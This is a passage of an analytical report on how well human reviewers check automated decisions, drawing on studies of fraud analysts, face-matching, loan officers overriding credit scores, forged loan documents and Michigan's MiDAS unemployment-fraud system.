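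The real explanations made the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of between 27% and 36% with a real explanation. They were most confident with LIME, which also led to the highest losses, although the difference in losses was not significant. The analysts rated the quality of the information much lower when they saw the fake explanations, so they could tell that something was wrong, but they didn't escalate more cases.

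These results are a reason to be cautious about studies that ask reviewers whether an explanation helped. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) reports that 24 anti-money-laundering professionals preferred explanations that traced a path of suspicious transactions over ones that listed features, and found the paths clearer and more useful. But the merchant's analysts also gave good ratings to explanations that did not improve their decisions, so these preferences are weak evidence that the paths would help reviewers catch more crime.

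### How many frauds the analysts find

The published catch rate of 49.3% includes escalated frauds, which the researchers counted as correctly decided. The published percentages correspond to about 75 frauds among the 500 orders reviewed with the score. The analysts declined 34 of these, escalated 3 and approved 38. If only the declined frauds count as caught, the catch rate is 45%.

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up analysis of the same decisions, confirms this way of counting. In the TreeInterpreter group, analysts declined 26 of 74 frauds and escalated another 4, which together make up the published 40.5%.

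The assumption matters more for cases reviewed without the score, because the analysts escalated about 29 of them, compared with only 11 of the cases reviewed with it. Each group of escalated cases seems to have included about three frauds. The score therefore mainly stopped the analysts from escalating genuine orders, which saved time without letting more fraud through.

The review band contains about 220 frauds for every 10,000 orders. At the rates measured with the score, the analysts would decline about 100 of these, escalate 9 and approve 111. They would also decline about 150 genuine orders, so more than half of the orders they declined would be genuine. The catch rate is based on only 75 frauds, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 61%, which corresponds to between about 84 and 134 frauds caught.

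Even so, this is much better than approving every order in the band. If all orders had the same value, catching the frauds would save the value of 325 orders, and declining genuine ones would lose the value of 120. The net saving would be the value of about 205 orders for 21 hours of work, or roughly ten orders per hour.

The analysts' advantage over the model is less certain. Martin and colleagues calculated that the model alone would have lost 13.3% of possible revenue on the orders reviewed with the score, compared with 9.2% for the analysts. (The 9.2% is slightly above the 8.9% published earlier, probably because the two teams prepared the data differently.) The analysts also lost less than the model in each of the three groups with real explanations, by between 0.2 and 4.8 percentage points. The confidence intervals overlap in all four comparisons, but because the analysts lost less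 in every one, it is more likely than not that they improved on the model.

A second model might have done the analysts' job. Martin and colleagues trained one on 1,000 orders from the band, giving it the same information the analysts had. It lost 9.7% on the orders the analysts had reviewed with only the score, slightly more than they did. In the three groups with explanations, it lost less than the analysts, for example 7.1% compared with their 10.0% with TreeInterpreter. The researchers tuned and tested the model on the same orders, so these results somewhat overstate its performance. But they suggest that training a model specifically on the uncertain cases could provide part of what the analysts add.

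All of this evidence comes from three people at one merchant, reviewing orders from September to November 2019. Fraudsters' methods may have changed in the seven years since. Every analyst also went through the stages in the same order, so practice may explain some of the apparent effects of the score. The share of orders they approved rose from 72% in the first stage to 81% in the second and to between 82% and 86% in the third.

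Results could be better or worse in live work than in the experiment. One analyst found the experiment much less stressful than real reviewing because there were fewer orders to review in the time available. But analysts normally get feedback on their mistakes, and the experiment gave them none.

### Stricter systems leave harder errors

The analysts missed half the frauds, more likely because the cases were hard than because fraud was rare. About one order in seven in the set was fraudulent. The model had already removed the orders that looked clearly good or bad, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that it relies on the same signals as the analysts. If so, frauds that are hard for the model to identify will often be hard for people too.

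*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with face recognition. A face-recognition algorithm scores how alike two photos are and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches, where the algorithm mistakes two different people for the same person. The researchers asked whether people can still spot the false matches that get past a stricter threshold.

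The researchers ran four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy on photos of about 2,090 people. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds at which it would wrongly match one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs of different people. These thresholds mark out three ranges of scores, and from each range the researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs of different people. They also added the three lowest-scoring pairs that showed the same person.

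Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged the 12 pairs from one algorithm, with no time limit. They didn't see the algorithm's score or decision. The results below count "not sure" as a judgement that the photos show different people.

| Range of the algorithm's false match rate | False matches that reviewers accepted | False matches that reviewers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 91.5% |
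| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | about 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 21% | 79% |

Reviewers caught most false matches in every range, but the share they missed more than doubled between the lowest range and the highest. In the highest range, they accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms and 29% of those from another, even though the algorithms were similarly accurate on their own. A buyer who compares only the algorithms' own error rates wouldn't notice this difference.

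A stricter threshold still leaves fewer errors overall. If an algorithm compares a million pairs of different people and a person reviews every match, a threshold of one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, of which the reviewers would accept about 88 at the measured rates. A threshold of one in 100,000 produces only 10 false matches, of which they would accept two or three. An organisation that assumes its reviewers will still catch 91% of false matches at the stricter threshold will therefore be too optimistic.

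The reviewers also rejected 33% of the true matches. Someone who catches 79% of false matches but rejects 33% of true ones reduces total errors only if more than 29% of the matches they review are false. At a border or a bank, the share of false matches would normally be far lower. As with payments, review could still be worthwhile if a missed impostor does much more harm than a false alarm.

The true matches were the hardest ones available, so reviewers would probably reject fewer true matches in ordinary use. The false matches were also the hardest in each range. Three quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have made the volunteers more willing to reject a match.

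The main weakness is the small number of photos. Because some pairs appeared in more than one algorithm's test, the highest range contained only nine distinct pairs. The 801 volunteers give a precise estimate of how hard those nine pairs are, but a different nine might have been easier or harder. Trained examiners would probably do better, but the poorer photos common in real use would make the task harder for everyone.

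### When reviewers see the machine's answer

Knowing the machine's answer changes how people judge faces. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 online participants judged 78 pairs of faces. They first answered alone, then saw the answer of a simulated system that they knew was right 92.3% of the time. They could then change their own answer.

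Seeing the system's answer raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the 92.3% the system would have scored alone. The system made 6 mistakes in 78 pairs, while the average participant made 16 or 17 even after seeing its answers.

Participants made things worse both by overruling the system when it was right and by giving up correct answers when it was wrong. They made 774 judgements of pairs that the system got wrong, and in 138 of these (18%) they switched from the right answer to the wrong one. Participants who had been guessing switched 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had been certain.

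Each pair of photos stayed on the screen for only 2, 5 or 10 seconds and was gone before the system gave its answer. This makes the test harder than most real review, where a person surprised by the machine's answer can look at the evidence again. Participants relied on the system more when they had less time. The system made only two errors at each time limit, too few to tell whether hurried people accept more of them.

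Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, left the photos on the screen and still found a large effect. In two of their experiments, people's accuracy was about 19 and 29 percentage points lower on pairs where the AI was wrong. Some of that gap may exist because those pairs are hard for everyone. But in the experiment that also tested people without AI, performance with wrong advice was below overall performance with no advice.

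Kokje and colleagues tried two changes that might have made people more discerning. They told participants that the AI was 95% accurate, that it was 70% accurate, or nothing about its accuracy, and this made no significant difference. They also showed how similar the AI rated the two faces, alongside its verdict. This helped slightly when the AI was right but didn't help people catch its mistakes.

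In another experiment, they varied how often the paired faces belonged to different people and found no significant effect on accuracy. This is only weak evidence against the rare-target effect, because each low-mismatch block of 40 pairs contained just two or four mismatches.

People overrule even a system that makes no mistakes. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, used a face recognition system that was right about every pair of faces in the test, and told participants it had been more than 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs. No participant got every pair right.

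These results look much worse for human review than those from the merchant, where the analysts probably improved on the model. One likely reason is that the merchant's analysts were professionals and the people in these three studies were not. Another is that the merchant's analysts saw only uncertain cases, while the face-matching participants judged every pair, including many that the system could have settled without them. This gave the participants far more chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

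### Forged loan documents and language models

Some reviews depend on whether the documents can be trusted, and AI has made documents easier to forge. Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, used AI coding agents to turn 47 genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms into 134 forgeries. The agents replaced names, addresses and account or taxpayer numbers but left the amounts, dates and layout unchanged. Three experienced loan reviewers each checked one invented applicant's file for problems, including signs that documents were not authentic. Nobody told them the documents were forged.

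The reviewers returned 132 judgements and marked 115 of the documents as clear. They raised a concern that pointed to the forgery in only 14 cases (10.6%). They called three more documents suspicious because of features the genuine originals also had.

Most of the forgeries contained evidence that the reviewers could have found, because the editing had left some numbers inconsistent.

| Evidence in the file | Documents reviewed | Documents with a valid concern |
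|---|---|---|
| Numbers disagreed within the document | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Numbers disagreed only between documents | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| No inconsistency found | 31 | 0 |

Reviewers could not have exposed the documents in the last row by comparing numbers, however carefully they looked. Catching those would require outside evidence, such as a call to the bank that issued the statement. Among the other 101 documents, the reviewers missed 87 forgeries that they could have detected from the file. They were particularly bad at comparing one document with another, which is slow for people and easy for software. When they complained about a document's appearance, they blamed the wrong features, such as shaded backgrounds that were also in the genuine statements.

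The 10.6% doesn't measure how well loan reviewers in general detect forgery, because it comes from only three reviewers, each earning a flat $25 or $30 for work advertised as taking one to three hours. All the documents were forged, so the study couldn't measure how often the reviewers would suspect a genuine one. One reviewer corrected 18 judgements from suspicious to clear after reporting mislabelled results. The researchers work with Scam.ai, which has an interest in showing that people miss forgeries. No machine had approved the documents, so automation bias cannot explain the misses.

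Few experiments with language models have measured how people review fraud alerts. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), human advisers endorsed 13% to 14% of fraudulent investments, while language models endorsed almost none. This suggests a language model could provide a useful second opinion. But advising an investor differs from working through a queue of alerts, and the result doesn't show whether a reviewer would notice when the model was wrong.

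*Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to draft the reports financial companies file about suspected money laundering, which investigators then check. Its drafts were 70% complete on average and saved investigators about 61% of their time. Some of that saving could come from investigators checking less carefully, and testing this would require giving them drafts with known errors.

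Researchers often have to guess at figures for human fraud review. *PixSim* (2026), which describes a simulator of fraud in instant payments, reports finding no public source for how long analysts take per case, so the simulator assumes a median of six minutes. It also assumes that analysts stop between 50% and 85% of the frauds they review, depending on the type, and wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate payments. The merchant's analysts, who judged a different kind of payment, stopped 49% of frauds and wrongly declined 12% of genuine orders.

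## Trials and lending records on loan officers who can overrule a score

The merchant's fraud analysts worked largely from the same data as the model. A loan officer may have information that the model doesn't, for example from talking to the applicant or from years of doing business with them, and could use it to improve on the score. But officers who are free to overrule a score can also favour people they know or lend too much to meet a target.

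### Professionals who knew the system discriminated

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that banking and personnel professionals did not correct a discriminatory system.

An earlier conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), describes the design. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as applicants. In the lending task, each applicant received a loan worth €4.30, which was then tripled, and decided how much to pay back. In the hiring task, applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes.

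The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans.

Next, 1,411 professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. One group of 460 decided alone, 474 received recommendations from a fair model, and 477 received recommendations from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Users of the generic model could see that it discriminated. The researchers warned them that relying on it might lead to discrimination, and the screen listed the grade each applicant received for gender and nationality.

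Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With a fair model, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias did not. With a generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians.

Participants were equally likely to follow either type of model and followed neither closely. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they picked the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model. They therefore often overruled the generic models, but this did not remove the discrimination.

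The professionals could see the discrimination, so these results don't show that people fail to notice it. Nobody had asked them to correct it, and their pay gave them no reason to. The generic lending model was also more accurate than the fair one (91.7% versus 84.5%), although the researchers had no separate test data and may have overestimated both figures. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A bank that relies on its staff to correct discrimination would at least need to tell them to do so.

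### Private information about borrowers

Overruling a score is more useful when the lender has information the model lacks. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a field experiment with 428 suppliers that sold goods to businesses on credit and had nearly 500,000 customers between them. All of them used Credit2B, a service that predicts which customers will pay on time and recommends a credit limit for each.

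At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers got a slider that let them raise or lower a recommended limit to "incorporate your expertise and private information". The other suppliers could still lend more or less than Credit2B recommended, but only as far as their employers' rules allowed, and some needed a senior manager's approval. The experiment therefore compared people who had more discretion with people who had less, rather than comparing people with a machine.

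The gap between what suppliers lent and what the model recommended grew by 18% more in the slider group than in the other group. The slider group's total lending didn't change measurably, so its suppliers were mostly moving credit from some customers to others. Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more in the slider group. Its customers' scores from Experian, a separate credit bureau, also rose by two to three points more on a 100-point scale.

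Almost all of the improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little information. The extra discretion made no measurable difference for public companies or for private ones that were on social media. Suppliers were more likely to have written comments about the customers whose limits they changed most, which suggests that they were acting on things they knew. One supplier wrote that a customer had promised to pay eventually because the supplier had offered generous terms from the start.

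Discretion made payment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. But orders rose by 68% more in the slider group overall, so suppliers may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. The model predicted only whether customers would pay on time, while the suppliers also cared about selling their goods. An override that led to late payment may therefore still have been a good business decision.

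The experiment has several weaknesses. Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions, and the researchers didn't register their comparisons between types of customer in advance. Costello also sits on Credit2B's advisory board. The model dates from 2017, so a newer one might already use some of the information that only suppliers had then.

Evidence from medicine is similar. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists performed better on average when given more context about a case, but not when given an AI's predictions.

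### Officers who overrule a recent model

A newer model can still lack useful information about borrowers. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied 18,490 small-business loans that a Chinese company approved in 2024. The company's AI system draws on more than 20,000 variables and uses language models for part of its analysis. It recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. A loan officer then talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application, and makes the final decision.

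The company had let the AI decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023. It brought loan officers back because regulators had capped interest rates, which led the AI to reject so many applicants that the business struggled to grow. Part of the officers' job was therefore to approve more loans. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved.

On average, the officers lent more than the AI recommended (about 162,000 yuan compared with 127,000), charged less interest (14.5% compared with 18.2%) and gave borrowers longer to repay (25 months compared with 17). Chen and colleagues estimated that the officers' terms were more profitable than the AI's on 52% of the loans. But the officers' worst decisions were so costly that their terms earned less than the AI's overall, by an average of 0.5% of the amount lent.

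This average is weak evidence that the AI was better. The estimate assumes that each borrower would have accepted the AI's terms and repaid the same proportion of the loan, even when the AI would have refused to lend. But some borrowers would have turned down an 18% interest rate.

Comparing the officers' decisions with one another is more informative. The table shows how their contribution to profit, as a percentage of the amount lent, varied with the circumstances.

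| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|
| Officer noted that the borrower's family would help | +0.86 |
| Officer noted an explanation for a lawsuit | +0.60 |
| Officer wrote long comments | +0.52 |
| Officer noted the business's suppliers or customers | +0.51 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 |
| Borrower also had loans from other lenders | −1.39 |
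| Officer and borrower came from the same home town | −1.05 |
| Officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues | −0.70 |
| Officer had little experience of the borrower's industry | −0.68 |
| Officer decided in the last working hour on a Friday | −0.63 |
| Officer decided in the half hour before dinner | −0.37 |

A loan of 100,000 yuan, for example, earned about 1,050 yuan less profit when the officer and borrower came from the same town. Officers may have been lenient towards people from their own town. Officers who had fallen behind their colleagues may have approved weaker applications to catch up, since the number of loans they approved affected their bonuses.

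These are correlations, not the results of a randomised trial, so other explanations are possible. For example, borrowers with several loans may have been riskier in ways that made the officers' larger loans a bad idea. The results for Fridays and the time before dinner lost statistical significance when the researchers analysed all the circumstances together.

In July 2024, the company began giving default rates and the number of loans equal weight when evaluating officers. After that, shared home towns no longer had a significant effect, and several kinds of information about borrowers became more valuable. But officers did even worse with unfamiliar industries and with borrowers who had other loans, and fatigue began to have a significant effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that paying attention to quality made the work more demanding.

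### People and machines deciding separately

An older experiment compared human underwriters, who assess applications and set loan terms, with a machine that did the whole job. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied a large US car lender that introduced automated underwriting in 2013. The lender randomly sent about two million applications either to the machine or to its underwriters and made about 140,000 loans.

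The machine's loans earned a profit of about 29.1%, roughly 10% more than the 26.4% earned on the underwriters' loans. The machine's loans also carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, and their borrowers were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a relative reduction of 6.8%.

Part of the difference seems to come from the underwriters' wish to win business, because several lenders may bid for the same car loan. This lender required special approval and a higher interest rate for high-risk borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Underwriters could make a competitive offer to a risky borrower just below that limit, and they approved a larger share of loans there. Within three years, the default rate just below the limit was 8 percentage points (38%) lower for the machine's loans than for the underwriters'.

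The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and the machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on riskier and more complicated ones. In the trade credit experiment, discretion helped most with customers the model had little data on. These results are compatible because a thin credit file gives a person an advantage over the model only if the person has another source of information. The suppliers in the trade credit experiment dealt with their customers directly, while car lenders usually receive applications electronically from a dealer.

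The car lender's underwriters worked in place of the machine, so the experiment doesn't measure what they would have added by reviewing its decisions. It also took place when past loans were a fairly good guide to future ones.

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) compared automated and human underwriting before and after COVID-19 made past loans a poorer guide. At the lending arms of Nissan and Volkswagen, the chance that a machine approved a loan without human review jumped at certain credit scores. Khoei compared borrowers just above and below those scores, using 179,968 loans made between 2018 and 2022. Before the pandemic, automated and human underwriting performed about equally well. After it began, automated loans were an estimated 3.6 percentage points more likely than human-reviewed ones to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely to default within three years.

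The three-year figure is hard to take literally, because only 2.7% of all loans in the sample defaulted within three years. Crossing one of these credit scores changed the chance of automation by only about 8 percentage points, so the method scales up a small difference in defaults, along with any error in it. But in a wider comparison, lenders that had automated all their underwriting also did worse after the pandemic began than lenders that had kept some underwriters, mainly with borrowers with low incomes or low credit scores.

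The underwriters' loans became smaller and had shorter terms compared with the automated loans. Khoei suggests that underwriters expected layoffs in the worst-hit industries and distrusted credit scores that payment relief had inflated. Lenders with underwriters sent them only slightly more applications during the pandemic, partly because existing staff had little spare time and hiring was slow. Keeping underwriters available for a crisis therefore helps only to the extent that they have time for more cases.

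### Adding information or merely confirming

A loan officer adds information by finding out something missing from the model's data, such as that a borrower has settled a lawsuit. An officer who reads the same file and agrees with the score only confirms it. In the extreme case, people sign without reading, as US bank employees did with foreclosure affidavits.

At the Chinese small-business lender, information about family support and lawsuits added significantly more profit when officers overruled the AI's refusal than when they agreed with its approval. Sharing a home town with the borrower also reduced profit more when officers overruled a refusal. One therefore could not tell from a high override rate whether the officers were using good information or doing favours.

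A lender can ask officers to record the new fact behind each override. Lenders or researchers can later check whether loans with a particular kind of reason turned out well, as Chen and colleagues did with the officers' comments. A written reason doesn't prove that the decision was sound, since officers can also write one to justify a decision they made for other reasons.

People can sometimes improve on a score without new facts. *Second Opinions* (2026) compares borrowers whose credit profiles looked identical and finds that those who went through human review paid higher interest rates. The reviewers' adjustments helped predict defaults even after accounting for the AI's predictions. The study attributes this mainly to better judgement of risk, although higher rates can themselves make loans harder to repay. It concludes that the reviewers interpreted the same information differently,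 and that some may also have raised rates out of caution.

In other cases, people have useful information but don't make full use of it. Paravisini and Schoar (2013), in *The Incentive Effect of IT*, ran a randomised trial at a bank that was introducing credit scores for small businesses. The bank's committees decided on the loans and could leave difficult cases to a manager. With the scores, they put in more effort and resolved more of those cases themselves. According to a summary by Innovations for Poverty Action (2014), the score gave the committees no new information and only condensed what the bank already knew into one number.

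The committees resolved almost as many additional cases when they only expected a score as when they received one, so reading the score can't explain most of the increase. One possible reason is that they expected others to compare their decisions with the score. A revised version of the paper (2015) also reports that lending became more profitable. In the contracting models described earlier, a better machine makes it harder to motivate people to check. This trial shows that a score can also motivate people to check, at least when they see it as a test of their own work.

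Two more recent field experiments also suggest that engagement matters. In Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?*, staff at an Asian microloan company made better decisions when they had both a lot of information about applicants and an explanation of the machine's assessment. The combination led them to rethink their decisions and reduced gender bias. The merchant's fraud analysts got no such benefit from explanations, perhaps because these didn't prompt them to look for anything new.

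Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) studied loan officers who worked with an algorithm in *The Power of Disagreement*. The officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to question its recommendations, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

### Refused loans leave no evidence

A lender learns whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022), Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues call this the selective labels problem, a term from a 2017 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues. The same problem affects fraud detection, because a merchant that declines an order never finds out whether it was fraudulent.

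| Model's recommendation | Officer's decision | What the lender learns |
|---|---|---|
| Lend | Lend | Whether the borrower repays |
| Lend | Refuse | Nothing |
| Refuse | Lend | Whether the borrower repays |
| Refuse | Refuse | Nothing |

When an officer refuses a loan that the model recommended, there is no repayment record to show whether the refusal was right. For this reason, the study of Chinese small-business loans covered only approved loans, so it may have missed some of the officers' best and worst decisions.

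Suppose a model recommends refusing 200 applicants, of whom 120 would have repaid. An officer overrules the model and lends to 20 of the 200; 15 repay and five default. The officer has corrected 15 of the 120 wrongful refusals, a catch rate of 12.5%. But the lender can't calculate this rate, because it doesn't know that the other 105 people would have repaid.

The loans the officer made are a poor guide to how the other applicants would have done. Three quarters of those 20 borrowers repaid, while 60% of all 200 applicants would have repaid. The officer chose the 20 because they looked promising, so their results reflect the officer's judgement more than the quality of the model's refusals.

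If the officer had confirmed all 200 refusals, the lender's records would contain no visible mistakes. An officer evaluated only on defaults therefore has a reason to agree with every refusal. The Chinese lender partly offsets this by giving equal weight to defaults and the number of loans, although rewarding loan volume also encourages officers to approve weak applications.

Selective labels can also hide discrimination. If a model wrongly refuses people from one group and officers confirm the refusals, the lender collects little evidence that people in that group would have repaid. A new model trained on the lender's past loans may then repeat the mistake.

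The problem is less severe when lenders decide how much to lend rather than whether to lend. In the trade credit experiment, suppliers mostly raised or lowered credit limits, so they could still see whether a customer with a reduced limit paid on time. Random assignment also helped in the car loan experiment, because the machine and the underwriters received similar applicants. But only about 7% of the applications became loans, and the lender could observe repayment only on those.

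Leitão and colleagues point out that a lender can compare decision-makers by how many applicants they refuse and how many of their borrowers default. Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 randomly assigned applications and both refuse 300. If 70 of the first officer's borrowers default and 42 of the second's do, the second is probably better at choosing borrowers. This comparison doesn't show how many of the applicants each officer refused would have repaid.

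To estimate that number, a lender could lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. In the example with 200 refusals, if the lender made loans to 50 of them at random, about 30 would repay and 20 would default. The lender could then estimate that between about 46% and 74% of the people it refuses would repay. It would lose money on the defaults, but it could limit the losses by keeping the loans small.

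## Audits of human review in fraud findings, money-laundering alerts and foreclosures

A lender that refuses an applicant rarely learns whether the refusal was right. Michigan has much better evidence about its own decisions because it reopened more than 60,000 findings of unemployment fraud and reversed most of them. An enforcement order against US Bank and sworn testimony from mortgage employees also describe in detail how human confirmation worked day to day.

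Most of Michigan's fraud findings were wrong, and about half of the transactions that US Bank sampled from just below its alert limits were suspicious enough to report. The theory that people check less when errors are rare therefore cannot explain what went wrong in either case.

### How Michigan's system decided fraud cases

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud and decide cases. According to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS looked for mismatches between the wages employers reported and the benefits people claimed. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire.

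A claimant who didn't answer within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, received an automatic finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to this finding, even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS had no way to assess intent. It followed "logic trees", fixed sequences of rules supplied by the agency, and usually made its decisions at night.

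The system then sent notices demanding repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days or pay, the system intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from their wages.

One of the agency's rules produced many of the errors. Employers often reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week. When the agency lacked weekly figures, it spread the quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks. Someone who earned $7,800 in six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned $600 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks when they had no work.

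In one case before the court, the agency listed wages of $733.45 for each of 13 weeks in a row. It demanded repayment of $4,706 in benefits and a penalty of $18,824. The identical figures show how the agency calculated the wages, but they don't prove that the claimant was honest, since the claimant later signed a bankruptcy settlement admitting fraud.

CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had recommended that examiners review the decisions MiDAS proposed. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval to reject a decision but not to accept one, so even this design would have made accepting easier. The agency instead let MiDAS decide many cases alone.

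### Comparing computer findings with staff findings

The agency later reviewed the fraud findings that people had not appealed. The table gives the final results from *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), published by the agency's parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency. The numbers of reversals are approximate because the source gives only percentages.

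| | Decided by computer | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed | about 34,200 | about 9,900 |

News reports often give a higher error rate of 93% for the computer. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported this figure, which comes from an early batch of cases. The state reversed 20,965 of the 22,427 findings in that batch, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. If the whole batch belongs to the 40,195 in the final count, the state reversed only about 74% of the remaining computer findings. The early batch was therefore unrepresentative, and 85% is the better figure to compare with 44%.

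These figures don't establish that investigators cut the error rate in half, because nobody randomly assigned cases to the computer or to investigators, and the two groups may have differed from the start. The review also covered only cases that ended in a fraud finding, so it left out any case that an investigator correctly dropped.

The results are compatible with very different catch rates. If investigators received the same mix of cases as the computer, with 85 wrong findings for every 15 right ones, and upheld all the right ones, they must have stopped about 73 of the 85 to bring the share of wrong findings down to 44%. That is a catch rate of 86%. If instead only 44% of the cases they received were wrong, they could have confirmed every one without reading it, with a catch rate of zero.

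It's also unclear how many of the cases in the second group involved a person's judgement. MiDAS recorded a name beside each stage of a case, or the word "batch" if the system had changed the stage automatically. In one claimant's file, an employee had opened the cases, but "batch" appeared beside the decisions, which went through within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness nevertheless testified that an examiner had decided them. If the agency counted cases like this as referred to an investigator, some of the errors in that group came from automated decisions.

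### Why investigators' findings were wrong

Investigators who did make decisions used the same logic trees as MiDAS, so they could follow the agency's rules perfectly and still make a wrong finding. By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 findings with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them (47.5%), according to its interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The last column of the table covers whether an examiner could have avoided the error when making the original decision.

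| Reason for the reversal | Share of reversals | Could the examiner have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% | Only by departing from the agency's practice |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% | Perhaps, by contacting the claimant |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | Only by waiting or asking for it |
| There was no overpayment | 5% | Probably, from the file |
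| A hearing office returned the case | 0.5% | Unclear |

Only about 340 of the reversals (the 5% with no overpayment) look like errors a careful examiner could have found by rereading the file. Automation bias therefore explains little of the failure. More time per case would have helped only if examiners had used it to get weekly wage records or talk to claimants.

A reversal also doesn't mean the claimant had done nothing wrong. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging of quarterly wages, so the agency reversed findings based on it unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which were often hard to get. According to the Talent Investment Agency, most people whose findings were reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to, without intending fraud. They might still have owed the benefits, but not the penalty, which was often several times larger.

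Appeals might have corrected more of these mistakes while the system was running, but many claimants learned of the findings only after the deadline to appeal. A state audit found that judges upheld 8% of the fraud findings that were appealed, compared with 21% of the agency's other appealed decisions, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The other 92% of fraud findings includes cases that judges dismissed, modified or sent back to the agency, so judges didn't rule that all of them were wrong.

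A prompt appeal didn't necessarily stop collection. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court described how the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman in December 2014. Bauserman protested in time, but the hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which took Bauserman's tax refund in June 2015. The agency didn't declare its findings void and return the money until September 2015, after reviewing the information Bauserman had submitted.

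The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The ban alone would not have prevented the errors that investigators made under the old rules, because those findings already involved a person.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was refunding more than $20.8 million by August 2017. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a further $20 million class-action settlement in October 2022. A court approved the settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024, according to Carr (2024), *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

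MiDAS stayed in use for other work long after 2015. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said it was replacing the system partly because it could not make changes quickly. The replacement started on 9 November 2026. Briscoe (2026) reports in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* that officials want it to automate routine work and leave staff more time for complex claims. This plan resembles the online merchant's review band, and it also leaves open how the agency will find errors in the cases it treats as routine.

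### From a money-laundering alert to a report

US banks must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, the Treasury Department's financial crimes agency. A bank's rule-based monitoring software generates an alert when transactions match a suspicious pattern. An investigator examines the alert, and the bank either closes it or files a suspicious activity report. Filing a report doesn't establish that anyone committed a crime.

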